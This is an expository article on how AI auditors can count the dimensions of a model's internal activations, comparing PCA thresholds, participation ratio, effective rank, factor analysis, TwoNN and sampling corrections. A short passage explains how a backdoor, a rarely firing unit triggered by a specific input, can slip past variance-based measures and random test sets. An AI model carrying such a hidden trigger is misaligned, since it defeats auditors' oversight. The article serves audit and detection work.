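# How many dimensions an auditor must inspect to understand a model's computation

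## What a dimension is, and why an auditor counts them

The dimensionality of a neural network's activity is the number of separate directions in which that activity varies. Neuroscientists developed the measurement for brain recordings, and it applies with little change to artificial networks, including language models. It gives an auditor a first estimate of how much there is to inspect inside the model.

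That person is usually an auditor, someone who examines a model for risks on behalf of a regulator, a customer or the developer itself. What an auditor can find out depends on their access to the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish black-box access, where the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, from white-box access. With white-box access, the auditor can also see the weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the network responds), observe the model's internal activity on any input, and alter the model. There are also levels of access between the two. The paper argues against relying on outputs alone, partly because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces accepts about 10⁴⁷ different inputs that are ten pieces long.

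Looking inside the model helps, but a single layer may produce thousands of numbers for every word piece. An auditor has time to study only some of these numbers, or some combinations of them, before signing a statement about how the model works, and so needs to know how many are enough.

### Activations as points in a space

A network consists of units arranged in layers. For a given input, each unit outputs one number, its activation, and the activations of a layer form a list of numbers, a vector. We can picture this vector as a point in a space with one axis per unit. A new input gives a different point, and a few thousand inputs give a cloud of points whose shape the auditor wants to know.

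Suppose a layer has two units, each with a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the unit's own mean. Suppose also that their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their means, is 0.9. Covariance is large and positive when the units rise and fall together, so the cloud of their activations is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal between the two axes.

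Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the axes of the cigar. It picks the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that holds most of the remaining variance, and so on until the directions run out. To find these directions, the analyst puts the variances and covariances into a square table *C*, the covariance matrix, and solves *Cv* = λ*v*. Each direction *v* is an eigenvector of the matrix, or principal component, and its eigenvalue λ is the variance of the cloud along it. The two-unit layer has eigenvalues of 1.9, for both units rising together, and 0.1, for one rising while the other falls. The first direction carries 95% of the variance, so an auditor who tracked only that direction would lose very little. As the neuroscientist Byron Yu says in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question*, when two neurons increase and decrease their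 activity together, "you only need one variable to describe them."

Suppose units A and B vary independently, each with variance 1, and a third unit, C, always outputs their sum. Every point in the cloud then lies on a tilted plane in the three-dimensional space, and the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. No input moves the layer's activity in the direction with eigenvalue 0, so the layer has three units but only two dimensions of activity.

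In real layers, the eigenvalues of the covariance are rarely exactly zero. Listed in descending order, they form the covariance spectrum, which usually trails off through many small values, so the analyst has to decide where to stop counting. A common rule is to count the components needed to reach a fixed share of the total variance. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* (Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2026) gives 80, 90, 95 and 99% as typical choices. The choice matters even in the toy layer, where a 70% threshold gives one dimension and an 80% threshold gives two. Some measures, such as the participation ratio, combine all the eigenvalues instead of using a cut-off.

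### Three correct answers to one question

PCA finds straight directions, but activity need not lie along straight lines. Neuroscientists therefore use "dimension" for several different quantities, and some of their disagreements about whether the brain is simple arise because each side has measured a different one. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, uses a sheet of paper to explain the differences. A printed page is two-dimensional, if one ignores its thickness. When the page is folded into an origami crane, it fills three dimensions, but the folding can be undone. PCA would recover the crane's three-dimensional shape but wouldn't help anyone read the text, which requires unfolding the sheet.

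The ambient dimension of a recording is the number of units recorded. The embedding dimension is the number of straight-line directions needed to hold the activity, which is three for the crane. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface that the activity forms, which is two for the crane, as for the flat page. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, use a ring to show how much the embedding and intrinsic dimensions can differ. A single angle locates any point on a ring, flat or warped, so its intrinsic dimension is one. Its embedding dimension is two if the ring is flat, but may be three or many more if it is warped.

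The best-known example from a living brain is that of grid cells. Each of these neurons fires when an animal passes through certain places, and those places form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded 149 grid cells from one group, or module, while a rat foraged in a square enclosure. They ran PCA and kept the first six components, which explained an especially large part of the variance. They then used a nonlinear method to reduce the six components to a picture, which looked like a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

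Such pictures can mislead, so the team also tested the shape directly in the six-dimensional data. They placed a ball around every data point, let the balls grow, and noted which holes in the merged shape lasted. A torus has one connected piece, two circular holes and one enclosed cavity. All six modules the team examined showed this combination, and the holes lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data. As the rat walked, the point representing the module's activity moved smoothly over the torus, and two angles were enough to locate it.

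The dimension of this activity is therefore 149, about six, or two. Perich counts all three as valid answers, but they depend on different things. One more electrode contact in the right place would raise the 149 to 150 without revealing anything about the rat. The six depends partly on where the researchers cut the spectrum. The two comes from the shape of the surface, and it did not change when the same rats ran on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the grid pattern of individual cells.

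Jazayeri and Ostojic give auditors a reason to keep more than the smallest count of dimensions. They propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects what information neural activity carries, while the embedding dimension reflects how the circuit processes it. In the motor cortex of monkeys, for example, activity that prepares a movement and activity that carries it out occupy directions at right angles to each other, which could keep the preparation from setting off the movement. Counting only the encoded variables would miss this arrangement. The proposal is still largely a hypothesis, and Jazayeri and Ostojic concede that direct evidence of brains communicating through such separate directions is lacking.

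The same gap between the counts appears in artificial networks, where it is easier to say what the answer should be. Fadanni and colleagues trained a small network with 256 internal units to respond immediately in the direction of a stimulus. Two variables should determine its internal state in this task, the time since the trial began and the angle of the response. A standard linear method gave seven dimensions, while a method that uses only small, nearly flat neighbourhoods of the cloud gave 2.35. The activity formed a cone, with time running along its length and the angle around it, and the cone bent through several further directions. Seven is therefore a serious overestimate of the number of variables, but two linear measurements would be far too few to record the activity and keep its shape.

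### The brain or the experiment

From the early 2000s, neuroscientists were surprised to keep finding that a few components could describe recordings of dozens or hundreds of neurons. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, called this result "almost universal" in tightly controlled experiments. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, then gathered 20 such experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects, with tasks that ranged from smelling to decision making. One data set had 993 recorded units and 12 dimensions, and another had 88 units and 8 dimensions. The studies did not all use the same share of variance, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but the gap between units and dimensions is too wide for that to explain it. Gao and colleagues thought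 it more likely that the experiments were simple than that the brain was. Neural activity has little opportunity to vary when an animal repeats one short reach hundreds of times. They derived an upper limit on the number of dimensions, called neural task complexity, from the extent of the task and the smoothness of the neural responses. If they are right, recording more neurons during the same reach will not raise the number of dimensions. Later experiments with richer stimuli and freer movement have found more dimensions, as Perich notes.

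An auditor who finds twelve dimensions in a language model has to ask whether the model does something simple or whether the test inputs were too similar, for example all customer-service questions.

### What changes when the network is artificial

The mathematics carries over in full, because covariance, eigenvalues and intrinsic dimension apply to any table of numbers with a row for each input and a column for each unit. However, the person analyzing the table is in a different practical situation.

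A neuroscientist can record only a tiny sample of a circuit. Gao and colleagues estimated that the relevant mammalian circuits contain a million to a billion neurons, while a typical experiment records hundreds, and that closing the gap at the historical rate of progress would take a century or two. Much of their theory is about when such a small sample is enough. An auditor with white-box access doesn't have this problem. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages: a researcher can record every unit without noise, for as many inputs as desired, and return to exactly the same units the next day. The researcher can also read the strength of every connection, switch off any unit or set it to a chosen value, and send a colleague the identical network.

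The analysis still depends on its inputs. An auditor can run as many as desired, but they will be a vanishing share of the 10⁴⁷ possible inputs, and somebody has to choose them. Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, warns that this kind of analysis "depends critically on the nature of the entered data", which is as true for a model as for a retina. Complete access to a network also does not amount to understanding it. Gao and Ganguli remarked in 2015 that one could run virtually any experiment on an artificial network, yet a meaningful account of how it works "still eludes us". Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience's analysis tools on artificial networks, because there is little evidence that the tools find what they are supposed to find.

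Most language models are transformers, which pass information along a residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for the residual stream. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, often as a direction in activation space. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding features. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them.

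*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these terms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model. The paper examines how the model places line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all positions with the same character count, from 1 to 150, and found that six principal components held 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages lie along a twisting curve within those six dimensions, so one coordinate is enough to locate a count on the curve. A dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder's covered the same curve with ten features. Averaging removes most of what the residual stream carries besides the character count, so the six dimensions describe only this quantity, not the size of the whole layer.

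### Is it there, and is anything missing?

Gurnee and colleagues also fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts a chosen quantity. Early in the model, a single probe predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. An auditor who wanted to know only whether the model carries information about its position in the line could stop after inspecting that one direction, because the six dimensions would not change the answer.

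To explain the behaviour, the team also had to find how the model represents the permitted line width, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word, as well as the components that compare two counts by lining up one curve against another. Their first attempt, which relied on probing and on swapping activations between runs, made little progress. In hindsight, this was because they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width. A probe can only test for a property that someone has already thought of, and it may fail if they describe the property slightly wrong.

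An audit that searches for a named property therefore needs a very different amount of inspection from one that must rule out unknown properties. The toy layer could also have a fourth unit, D, that outputs 1 on one input in 10,000 and 0 on all the others. Its variance would be about 0.0001, compared with a total of 4 for A, B and C, so a rule that keeps 99% of the variance would discard it. If the auditor draws 5,000 inputs at random, there is about a 61% chance that D never fires, in which case its measured variance is exactly zero. Recording every unit without noise would not help, and neither would repeating the run.

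D might be harmless, or it might be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Casper and colleagues say backdoors are among the failures that ordinary test sets tend to miss. An auditor who already suspects D can force it on and watch what the model does, but to say whether anything like D exists, the auditor needs an estimate of coverage, which is the share of the model's computation, on a stated range of inputs, that the audit has examined and can explain.

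## Choosing a measure of dimensionality

Researchers have at least seven ways of counting the dimensions of a layer's activity, and on the same data the counts can differ by a factor of fifty. Each method measures something different, so an auditor has to decide what they want to know before choosing one.

An invented layer with 4,096 units makes the comparison easier. The variance along its *n*th principal component is 1/*n*, so the eigenvalues are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/4,096. Real spectra can fall about this slowly, as Carsen Stringer and colleagues found in the visual cortex of mice. The eigenvalues add up to 8.895. The first component holds 11% of this total variance and the first ten hold 33%, which leaves two thirds spread across the other 4,086.

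The strictest count is the rank of the covariance matrix, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. Here the rank is 4,096, and it would still be 4,096 if the last 4,000 eigenvalues were a million times smaller. Most other measures give small eigenvalues less weight.

### Three counts from the covariance spectrum

The usual threshold rule, which counts the components needed for a fixed share *r* of the variance, gives the smallest *D* for which

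(λ₁ + … + λ_D) / (λ₁ + … + λ_N) ≥ *r*.

For the invented layer, *D* is 692 at a threshold of 80%, 1,683 at 90%, 2,626 at 95% and 3,748 at 99%. *D* is the number of directions an auditor must keep to copy the activations with a given accuracy. If the auditor discards the rest, the average squared error of the copy is the remaining share of the variance, 1 − *r*. This is useful for storing activations compactly or running a slow analysis on a compressed version. It gives no reason to prefer 80% to 95%, although the 95% threshold requires nearly four times as many directions.

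The participation ratio needs no threshold:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If *D* eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, the ratio is *D*, so it is 1 when one direction holds all the variance. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a softer count of the nonzero eigenvalues, because a tiny extra eigenvalue barely changes it but raises the rank by one. The ratio never exceeds the rank. It is also easy to compute. As Gao and colleagues point out, the numerator is the square of the summed variances of the units and the denominator is the sum of the squared entries of the covariance matrix, so the analyst can calculate the ratio without finding the eigenvalues.

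In the invented layer, the squared eigenvalues add up to 1.645, so the participation ratio is 8.895² / 1.645, or about 48. This doesn't mean that inspecting 48 directions is enough, though a rule of thumb can make it seem so. Gao and colleagues write that, for many uneven spectra, a number of components equal to the participation ratio explains about 80% of the variance. Their supplement gives 80 to 90% for several typical spectra, and Chun and colleagues cite the same paper for a figure of 70 to 80%.

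The rule works when the spectrum falls quickly. Gao and colleagues take eigenvalues that shrink exponentially, in proportion to e^(−*n*/*D*), and find a participation ratio of 2*D*, with the top 2*D* components holding about 86% of the variance. The rule fails when the eigenvalues fall as 1/*n*. The participation ratio is then 48, but the top 48 components hold only 50% of the variance, and reaching 80% takes more than fourteen times as many. The gap widens as the layer grows. With 16,384 units and the same spectrum, the participation ratio rises only to 64 and the top 64 components hold 46% of the variance, while the number needed to reach 80% triples to about 2,100.

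Because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, the largest ones influence it heavily. If the first eigenvalue of the invented layer doubles from 1 to 2, the participation ratio drops from 48 to 21, although the other 4,095 directions carry the same variance as before. The 80% threshold falls only from 692 to 566. The participation ratio is therefore best for comparisons, such as whether activity is more concentrated in one layer than in another, and is a poor estimate of how much there is to inspect.

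Entropy gives a count between these two. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed in 2007 to divide each value in the spectrum by the total, so that the shares *p*ₖ add up to 1, and then to compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ).

The sum, including its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which is largest when the shares are equal. Like the participation ratio, the effective rank equals *D* for *D* equal values and 1 when one direction holds all the variance. It uses logarithms instead of squares, so weak directions count for more, and it is never smaller than the participation ratio of the same spectrum. For the invented layer it is about 431, and the top 431 components hold 75% of the variance. An auditor might prefer the effective rank where many weak directions could matter together, but it is an average over the whole spectrum and gives no information about any particular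 weak direction.

### Two details that change the numbers

Both ratios depend on which values go into the formula. Roy and Vetterli define the effective rank with singular values, which measure how far a matrix stretches space in each direction. The singular values of a covariance matrix are the same as its eigenvalues, and using them gives the 431 above. The singular values of the table of activations, after subtracting each unit's mean, are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues. Taking square roots flattens the spectrum, which raises the effective rank of the same layer to about 3,140.

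The term "participation ratio" can likewise refer to different calculations. In *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, Hadfield (2026) applies the formula to the singular values of the activation table and notes that the function also goes by this name. His version gives about 1,800 for the invented layer, while the usual one gives 48. Both are valid, but anyone comparing two audits would have to know which one each team used.

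The other detail is centring, which means subtracting each unit's mean before the calculation. Chun and colleagues call it common practice in both neuroscience and machine learning. Without it, the layer's average activation counts as one more direction, possibly a very strong one. For example, if the average vector's squared length equals the layer's total variance and the vector points in no special direction, skipping centring would cut the participation ratio from 48 to about 4. That 4 would mostly reflect how far the activations are from zero on average, rather than how they vary.

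### What one number hides

Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, give an example of two different spectra with the same participation ratio. One has eigenvalues of 7, 7 and 1, and the other has eigenvalues of 9, 3 and 3. In both, the eigenvalues sum to 15 and their squares sum to 99, so the participation ratio is 15²/99, or about 2.27.

The clouds have different shapes. With eigenvalues of 7, 7 and 1, the cloud is a thick pancake, wide in two directions and thin in the third. With 9, 3 and 3, it is more like a rugby ball, long in one direction and equally narrow in the other two. An auditor who inspected the pancake's two wide directions would cover 93% of its variance. The rugby ball's long direction and one narrow direction would cover 80%, and the choice of narrow direction is arbitrary because both carry the same variance. The effective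 ranks do differ, at 2.44 and 2.59, but nobody could work out the shapes from those numbers either. A report can print three eigenvalues in full, and even a plot of 4,096 takes little space, so an audit has no good reason to give a ratio without the spectrum.

Measures based on the spectrum can also miss rarely used dimensions. Adding the rarely firing unit D from the previous section to the invented layer as an independent unit would raise the participation ratio by only about 0.001.

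### Directions that several units share

PCA treats all variance alike, whether it comes from one unit or from hundreds moving together. Factor analysis separates the two. It models the activations as random draws from a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance

*C* = *LL*ᵀ + Ψ.

The matrix *L* has a row for each unit and a column for each of *m* hidden factors, so *LL*ᵀ is the units' covariance due to these common factors. The matrix Ψ is diagonal and contains the variance unique to each unit.

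In *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) compute a shared dimensionality from this model. They first choose the number of factors *m* that best predicts held-out data, then count how many directions are needed to capture 95% of the variance in *LL*ᵀ. They include the second step because, with plenty of data, many values of *m* predict almost equally well, and the best one changes from run to run.

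They pair this count with the percentage of each unit's variance that is shared, averaged over units. They use two cases to show why both numbers are necessary. If a single common signal raises and lowers the activity of all neurons, the shared dimensionality is one and the percentage may be very high. If the neurons instead form pairs, each with its own weak common signal, the shared dimensionality is about half the number of neurons but the percentage is low. In recordings of 80 neurons from the visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques, with 400 one-second samples, they found an average of 4.3 shared dimensions and 52% shared variance.

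The invented layer's shared dimensionality depends on how its components lie relative to the units. If each component is a single unit, so that unit *n* has variance 1/*n* and no two units are correlated, then *LL*ᵀ is zero and the shared dimensionality is also zero. The participation ratio is still 48.

Setting the private variance aside makes sense for neurons. Williamson and colleagues interpret it as the random variability of spiking, which later stages of the brain can average away by pooling many cells. Nothing similar justifies doing so in a language model, where a unit that varies alone does so because of the input, and the next layer can read it. Factor analysis would put unit D's signal in Ψ and leave it out of the count. Unlike PCA, the method also depends on the choice of axes, which makes it awkward for a residual stream, because the layers read the stream through weight matrices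 that can mix all the axes. Shared dimensionality is a reasonable measure of how many patterns a layer's units produce together, but it shouldn't be the only count in an audit for hidden behaviour.

### Directions that repeat

Two methods that Stringer and colleagues published in 2019 count a direction only if its variance reappears in data not used to find it.

Cross-validated PCA requires two recordings of the responses to the same set of inputs. The analyst finds the principal components *u*ₙ in the first recording, then projects both recordings onto them and computes

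reliable varianceₙ = average over inputs *s* of (*u*ₙ · *x*ₛ⁽¹⁾)(*u*ₙ · *x*ₛ⁽²⁾),

where *x*ₛ⁽¹⁾ and *x*ₛ⁽²⁾ are the two responses to input *s*, each with its mean removed. A response to the input itself has the same sign both times, so the products are mostly positive. Noise is independent in the two recordings, so its products average out to zero. If the invented layer had noise with a variance of just 0.01 in every direction, the participation ratio of a single recording would be about 1,110, not 48. Given enough inputs, the cross-validated spectrum would return to 1/*n*. Chun and colleagues use the same trick of multiplying values from two repeats to remove noise from the participation ratio directly.

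Shared variance component analysis works without repeated inputs, so it suits recordings from a freely moving animal. The analyst splits the neurons into two groups and the recording into training and test periods. In the training periods, the method finds pairs of directions, one in each group, whose activity covaries most strongly. It then measures the covariance of each pair in the test periods. Dividing this by the average variance of the two directions gives the share of their variance that is reliable. A pattern counts as reliable only if it appears in both groups of neurons and in both the training and test periods.

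A language model's activations barely change when the auditor runs the same input twice, so cross-validated PCA would classify all 4,096 directions of the invented layer as reliable. The method is informative only if the auditor chooses a different kind of repeat, such as two paraphrases of one question. The reliable dimensions are then those preserved under rewording. Shared variance component analysis can be applied to a model without adapting the method, but like factor analysis it misses anything carried by a single unit, because it measures variance shared between separate groups of units and each unit belongs to only one group.

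### Counting from the distances between neighbours

*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, or TwoNN. Unlike the measures described so far, TwoNN can detect a curved surface, because it uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours.

Suppose the points lie on a surface of intrinsic dimension *d* and are spread evenly within any small neighbourhood. The volume within distance *r* of a point then grows as *r*ᵈ. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the ball of radius *r*₂, so the probability that the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁ exceeds *x* is *x*⁻ᵈ. For example, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the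 points on a line, a quarter of those on a plane, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. This probability doesn't depend on the density of the points, so the density can vary across the surface as long as it is nearly constant from a point to its second neighbour.

To estimate the dimension *d*, the analyst computes μ for every point and sorts the values. Let *F* be the fraction of points with a ratio no larger than μ. Then −ln(1 − *F*) should equal *d* × ln μ, so plotting one against the other gives a straight line through the origin with slope *d*. Facco and colleagues leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios, because a few outliers can tilt the line. In one test with a true dimension of 20 and many extreme values, leaving them out changed the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16. For 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the estimate was 2.01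 either way.

The estimate depends on scale. As the sample grows, neighbours get closer together, and at very short distances small irregularities look like real dimensions. Facco and colleagues placed 50,000 points on a plane with slight noise in 20 further directions. The estimate was two, the correct value, for samples of around 1,000 points, but higher for larger samples. They recommend repeating the estimate on samples of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes over which it stays constant.

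Facco and colleagues report that the estimator overestimates the dimension of sharp-edged cubes and bell-shaped clouds, while Hadfield finds that it underestimates the dimension of synthetic data. Even so, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) ranks it among the best estimators that treat small neighbourhoods as flat.

Several later estimators address TwoNN's weaknesses. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to more distant neighbours. The resulting estimator, Gride, copes better with noise and shows how the dimension changes with distance. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) averages a double logarithm of the distance ratio, with constants tuned to the sample size. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation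 via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) adapts the size of the neighbourhood to the data. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) applied TwoNN and Gride to 28 language models.

### Linear or nearest-neighbour

Hadfield compares his version of the participation ratio with TwoNN on 1,000 points in a plane. The ratio is 1.514 because the cloud of points is longer in one direction than in the other. TwoNN gives 1.942 because you can still move in two directions around almost every point. He suggests thinking of the ratio as a global measure and TwoNN as a local one.

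The gap can be much larger in the invented layer. Let unit *n* output √(2/*n*) × cos(π*nt*), where *t* is a property of the input that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The units are uncorrelated and unit *n* has variance 1/*n*, so the spectrum is the one used throughout this section, with a participation ratio of 48 and an 80% threshold of 692. But *t* alone determines all 4,096 activations, so the intrinsic dimension is one. If the units instead varied independently with the same variances, the intrinsic dimension would be 4,096, but the covariance matrix would be the same, so no calculation on that matrix can distinguish the two layers.

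TwoNN could estimate the curve's dimension correctly, but only with a lot of data. The fastest unit goes through 2,048 full cycles as *t* runs from 0 to 1, so TwoNN would need many times 4,096 inputs for neighbouring points to lie on the same smooth stretch of the curve. With fewer, its estimate would be far too high.

An auditor who plans to probe the activations or remove a direction from the residual stream should start with a linear measure, because both methods work on straight directions. In the layer that *t* controls, removing one direction would leave the value of *t* readable from many others. A nearest-neighbour estimate is the better guide to how many variables an explanation of the layer will need, at least on the inputs tested, but it doesn't identify those variables or show where to find them. A low TwoNN estimate next to a high linear count suggests a curved surface. The auditor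 can then look for the variables that change along it, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the character count.

| Measure | Question it answers | Invented layer | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components for a fixed share of variance | How many directions reproduce the activations to a stated accuracy? | 692 at 80%; 2,626 at 95% | Treating the threshold as a natural boundary, or the discarded variance as unimportant |
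| Participation ratio | How concentrated is the variance, compared with another layer or set of inputs? | 48 | Taking it for the number of directions that are enough to inspect |
| Effective rank | How widely does the variance spread if weak directions count for more? | 431 | Comparing values from eigenvalues with values from singular values |
| Shared dimensionality | How many patterns do several units produce together? | Depends on the units; can be 0 | Dismissing a signal in a single unit as noise |
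| Cross-validated PCA | Which directions respond in the same way when an input repeats? | All 4,096 if repeats are identical | Using exact repeats in a model that has no noise |
| Shared variance component analysis | Which patterns appear in two separate groups of units and in new data? | Depends on the units | Missing a signal that only one group carries |
| TwoNN | How many variables locate a point on the surface the activations form? | Anywhere from 1 to 4,096 | Reporting one sample size when the estimate changes with scale |

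## Correcting for too few inputs and for noise

The invented layer's spectrum was known exactly, but an auditor has to estimate a real layer's spectrum from a limited number of inputs. The errors are predictable. Too few inputs make the participation ratio too low, and noise makes it too high.

### How a small sample lowers the count

Three points always lie on a plane. Pospisil and Pillow (2024) use this fact in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex* to show that three responses can never reveal more than two dimensions, however many neurons produced them. In general, *P* inputs span at most *P* − 1 directions once the analyst subtracts the mean. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) notes in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* that 64 runs of a language model therefore cap the participation ratio at 63.

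The ratio falls short well before it reaches that cap. Its denominator, the sum of the squared eigenvalues, equals the squared dot product of two inputs' activation vectors, averaged over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. Suppose a layer has a total variance of 1 and a true participation ratio of 200. The squared dot product then averages 1/200 for pairs of different inputs but about 1 for self-pairs, because a vector's dot product with itself is its squared length. With 48 inputs, 48 of the 2,304 pairs are self-pairs. They make up 2% of the pairs but contribute 81% of the sum, which raises the average from 0.005 to 0.0257 and lowers the participation ratio from 200 to 39.

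Chun and colleagues derive a general approximation:

1/measured ≈ 1/inputs + 1/units + 1/true.

They compare the formula to electrical resistors in parallel, where the smallest resistance matters most. The number of units enters the formula in the same way as the number of inputs, because recording only a sample of neurons from a larger population causes the same kind of error. For 4,096 units and a true value of 200, the formula gives about 137 with 483 inputs and about 38 with 48 inputs. An auditor who records every unit in a layer has no larger population to estimate and can drop the term for units. The results then become 141 and 39.

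Using too few inputs also understates the differences between layers. If one layer has a true value of 50 and another 200, then 48 inputs give measured values of 24 and 39, so the measured ratio is 1.6 instead of 4.

The approximation assumes that the number of inputs, the number of units and the true value are all large, that all inputs produce activation vectors of about the same length, and that all units are about equally active. When the lengths vary, Chun and colleagues replace the number of inputs with a smaller effective number. If a tenth of the inputs produced all the activity, 483 inputs would count as about 48.

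Solving the equation for the true value is risky with a small sample. Suppose the true value is 200 and the 48 vectors vary in length just enough to make their effective number 45.6. The measured ratio is then 37, and an auditor who assumed equal lengths would calculate a true value of 164. The formula is useful for judging how serious the bias is, but removing the bias requires a different calculation.

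### Averaging over different inputs only

Chun and colleagues leave out every product that pairs an input with itself. In the example above, this leaves 2,256 pairs, whose products average 1/200, apart from sampling error. The correction works for vectors of any length. They correct the numerator, which is the square of the total variance, in the same way, replacing it with the average product of the squared lengths of two different inputs.

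Centring makes this harder. The analyst estimates the mean from the same inputs, so each centred vector contains a small part of every other input, and the product of two different centred vectors still includes products of an input with itself. Chun and colleagues expand the centred products into uncentred ones and average each over sets in which all the inputs differ. The longest products involve four inputs, so the method needs at least four. With 483 inputs there are about 54 billion ordered sets of four, too many to visit one at a time, but each sum over distinct inputs equals an ordinary sum minus the overlaps. For two inputs, this is the sum over all pairs minus the self-pairs. The formulas for three and four inputs are longer, but the computing time still grows no faster than for the uncorrected ratio.

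When the recorded units are also a sample, the two units in each product must differ too. When every unit in the layer is recorded, correcting only for the inputs is enough.

Even after these corrections, the ratio is slightly biased, although its numerator and denominator are each right on average. An auditor can reduce this bias by repeating the calculation on many random subsets, averaging the numerators and denominators separately, and then dividing the two averages.

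Chun and colleagues remove noise by taking one factor of each product from one run and the other factor from a second run, as in cross-validated PCA. This works even if the noise is stronger where the response is stronger. It fails when a disturbance lasts through both runs, such as slow drift in a brain recording. They suggest adding more repeats and averaging over all pairs, but this cannot remove a disturbance common to every repeat.

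### Tests on artificial data, brains and Llama 3

To make artificial data with a true dimension of 50, Chun and colleagues gave each input and each unit a random vector of 50 numbers, took the dot product of each input's vector with each unit's, and added noise with a variance of 0.2. With 200 inputs and 100 units, the approximation predicts an uncorrected ratio of about 29. The corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of inputs and units, with a slight bias when either number was very small. The experiment is a weaker test of the correction for noise, because the noise variance was less than half a percent of the signal's variance of 50.

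They then tested the estimates on four sets of recordings of responses to natural images, taken from the primary visual cortex of mice, two higher visual areas in macaques, and human brain scans. Nobody knows the true dimension of these responses, so the team drew random subsets of the images or the recording sites and checked how much each estimate changed. The uncorrected ratio rose with the number of images and the number of sites. Correcting for only one of these left the estimate dependent on the other. The full correction gave nearly the same value for all subset sizes.

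The method partly guarantees that stability. The corrected numerator and denominator, averaged over all possible subsets of the images, exactly equal those of the full set. A flat curve confirms that the algebra works and that dividing one by the other introduces little bias, but it doesn't show that a new set of images would give the same answer. The evidence for accuracy comes from the artificial data, where the answer was known.

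The language-model test used the base version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and 483 sentences in each of nine languages, including English, French, Kazakh and Greek. For each sentence, the team took a layer's 4,096 activations at the last token. They calculated the dimension for each language, then averaged the results. As expected when every unit is visible, correcting for units made almost no difference, and correcting for inputs accounted for nearly all of the change in the estimate.

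With only a tenth of the sentences, about 48, the uncorrected ratio was much too low in many layers. It kept the overall shape of the profile, which rises towards the middle of the model and then falls, but flattened finer differences between layers that the corrected estimate showed. A small uncorrected sample may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know roughly where in a model the activity is most spread out, but it may not be enough to say how many dimensions a layer has.

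### Other corrections, and what noise does to them

Pospisil and Pillow had already found a problem with cross-validated PCA, which measures reliable variance along directions found in noisy data. If noise tilts the first direction away from the one where the true signal varies most, the measured variance will be too small, however careful the second recording is.

Their alternative uses two repeats to estimate the averages of the eigenvalues, their squares and several higher powers, without relying on individual directions. It then finds the spectrum that best fits those averages. In a simulation with 1,000 neurons, 500 stimuli and two repeats, both methods did well when noise was low. When noise was high, cross-validated PCA badly misjudged the largest eigenvalues, while the new method still recovered the spectrum. Pospisil and Pillow then reanalysed the mouse recordings in which Stringer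 and colleagues had found eigenvalues falling roughly as 1/*n*. They found a shallow slope for the early components and a steeper one for the later ones. The later components fell about 20% more steeply than in the original analysis, so the activity had fewer dimensions than it had seemed to.

Chun and colleagues object that this correction needs strong assumptions about the data and accounts for the limited number of stimuli but not the limited number of neurons. Pospisil and Pillow prove that their averages are unbiased for any distribution with finite moments. Still, to turn a few averages into a whole spectrum, the analyst must choose a shape for it, such as one slope or two. The analyst needs to make that choice to estimate how quickly the weak directions fade, but not to estimate the participation ratio.

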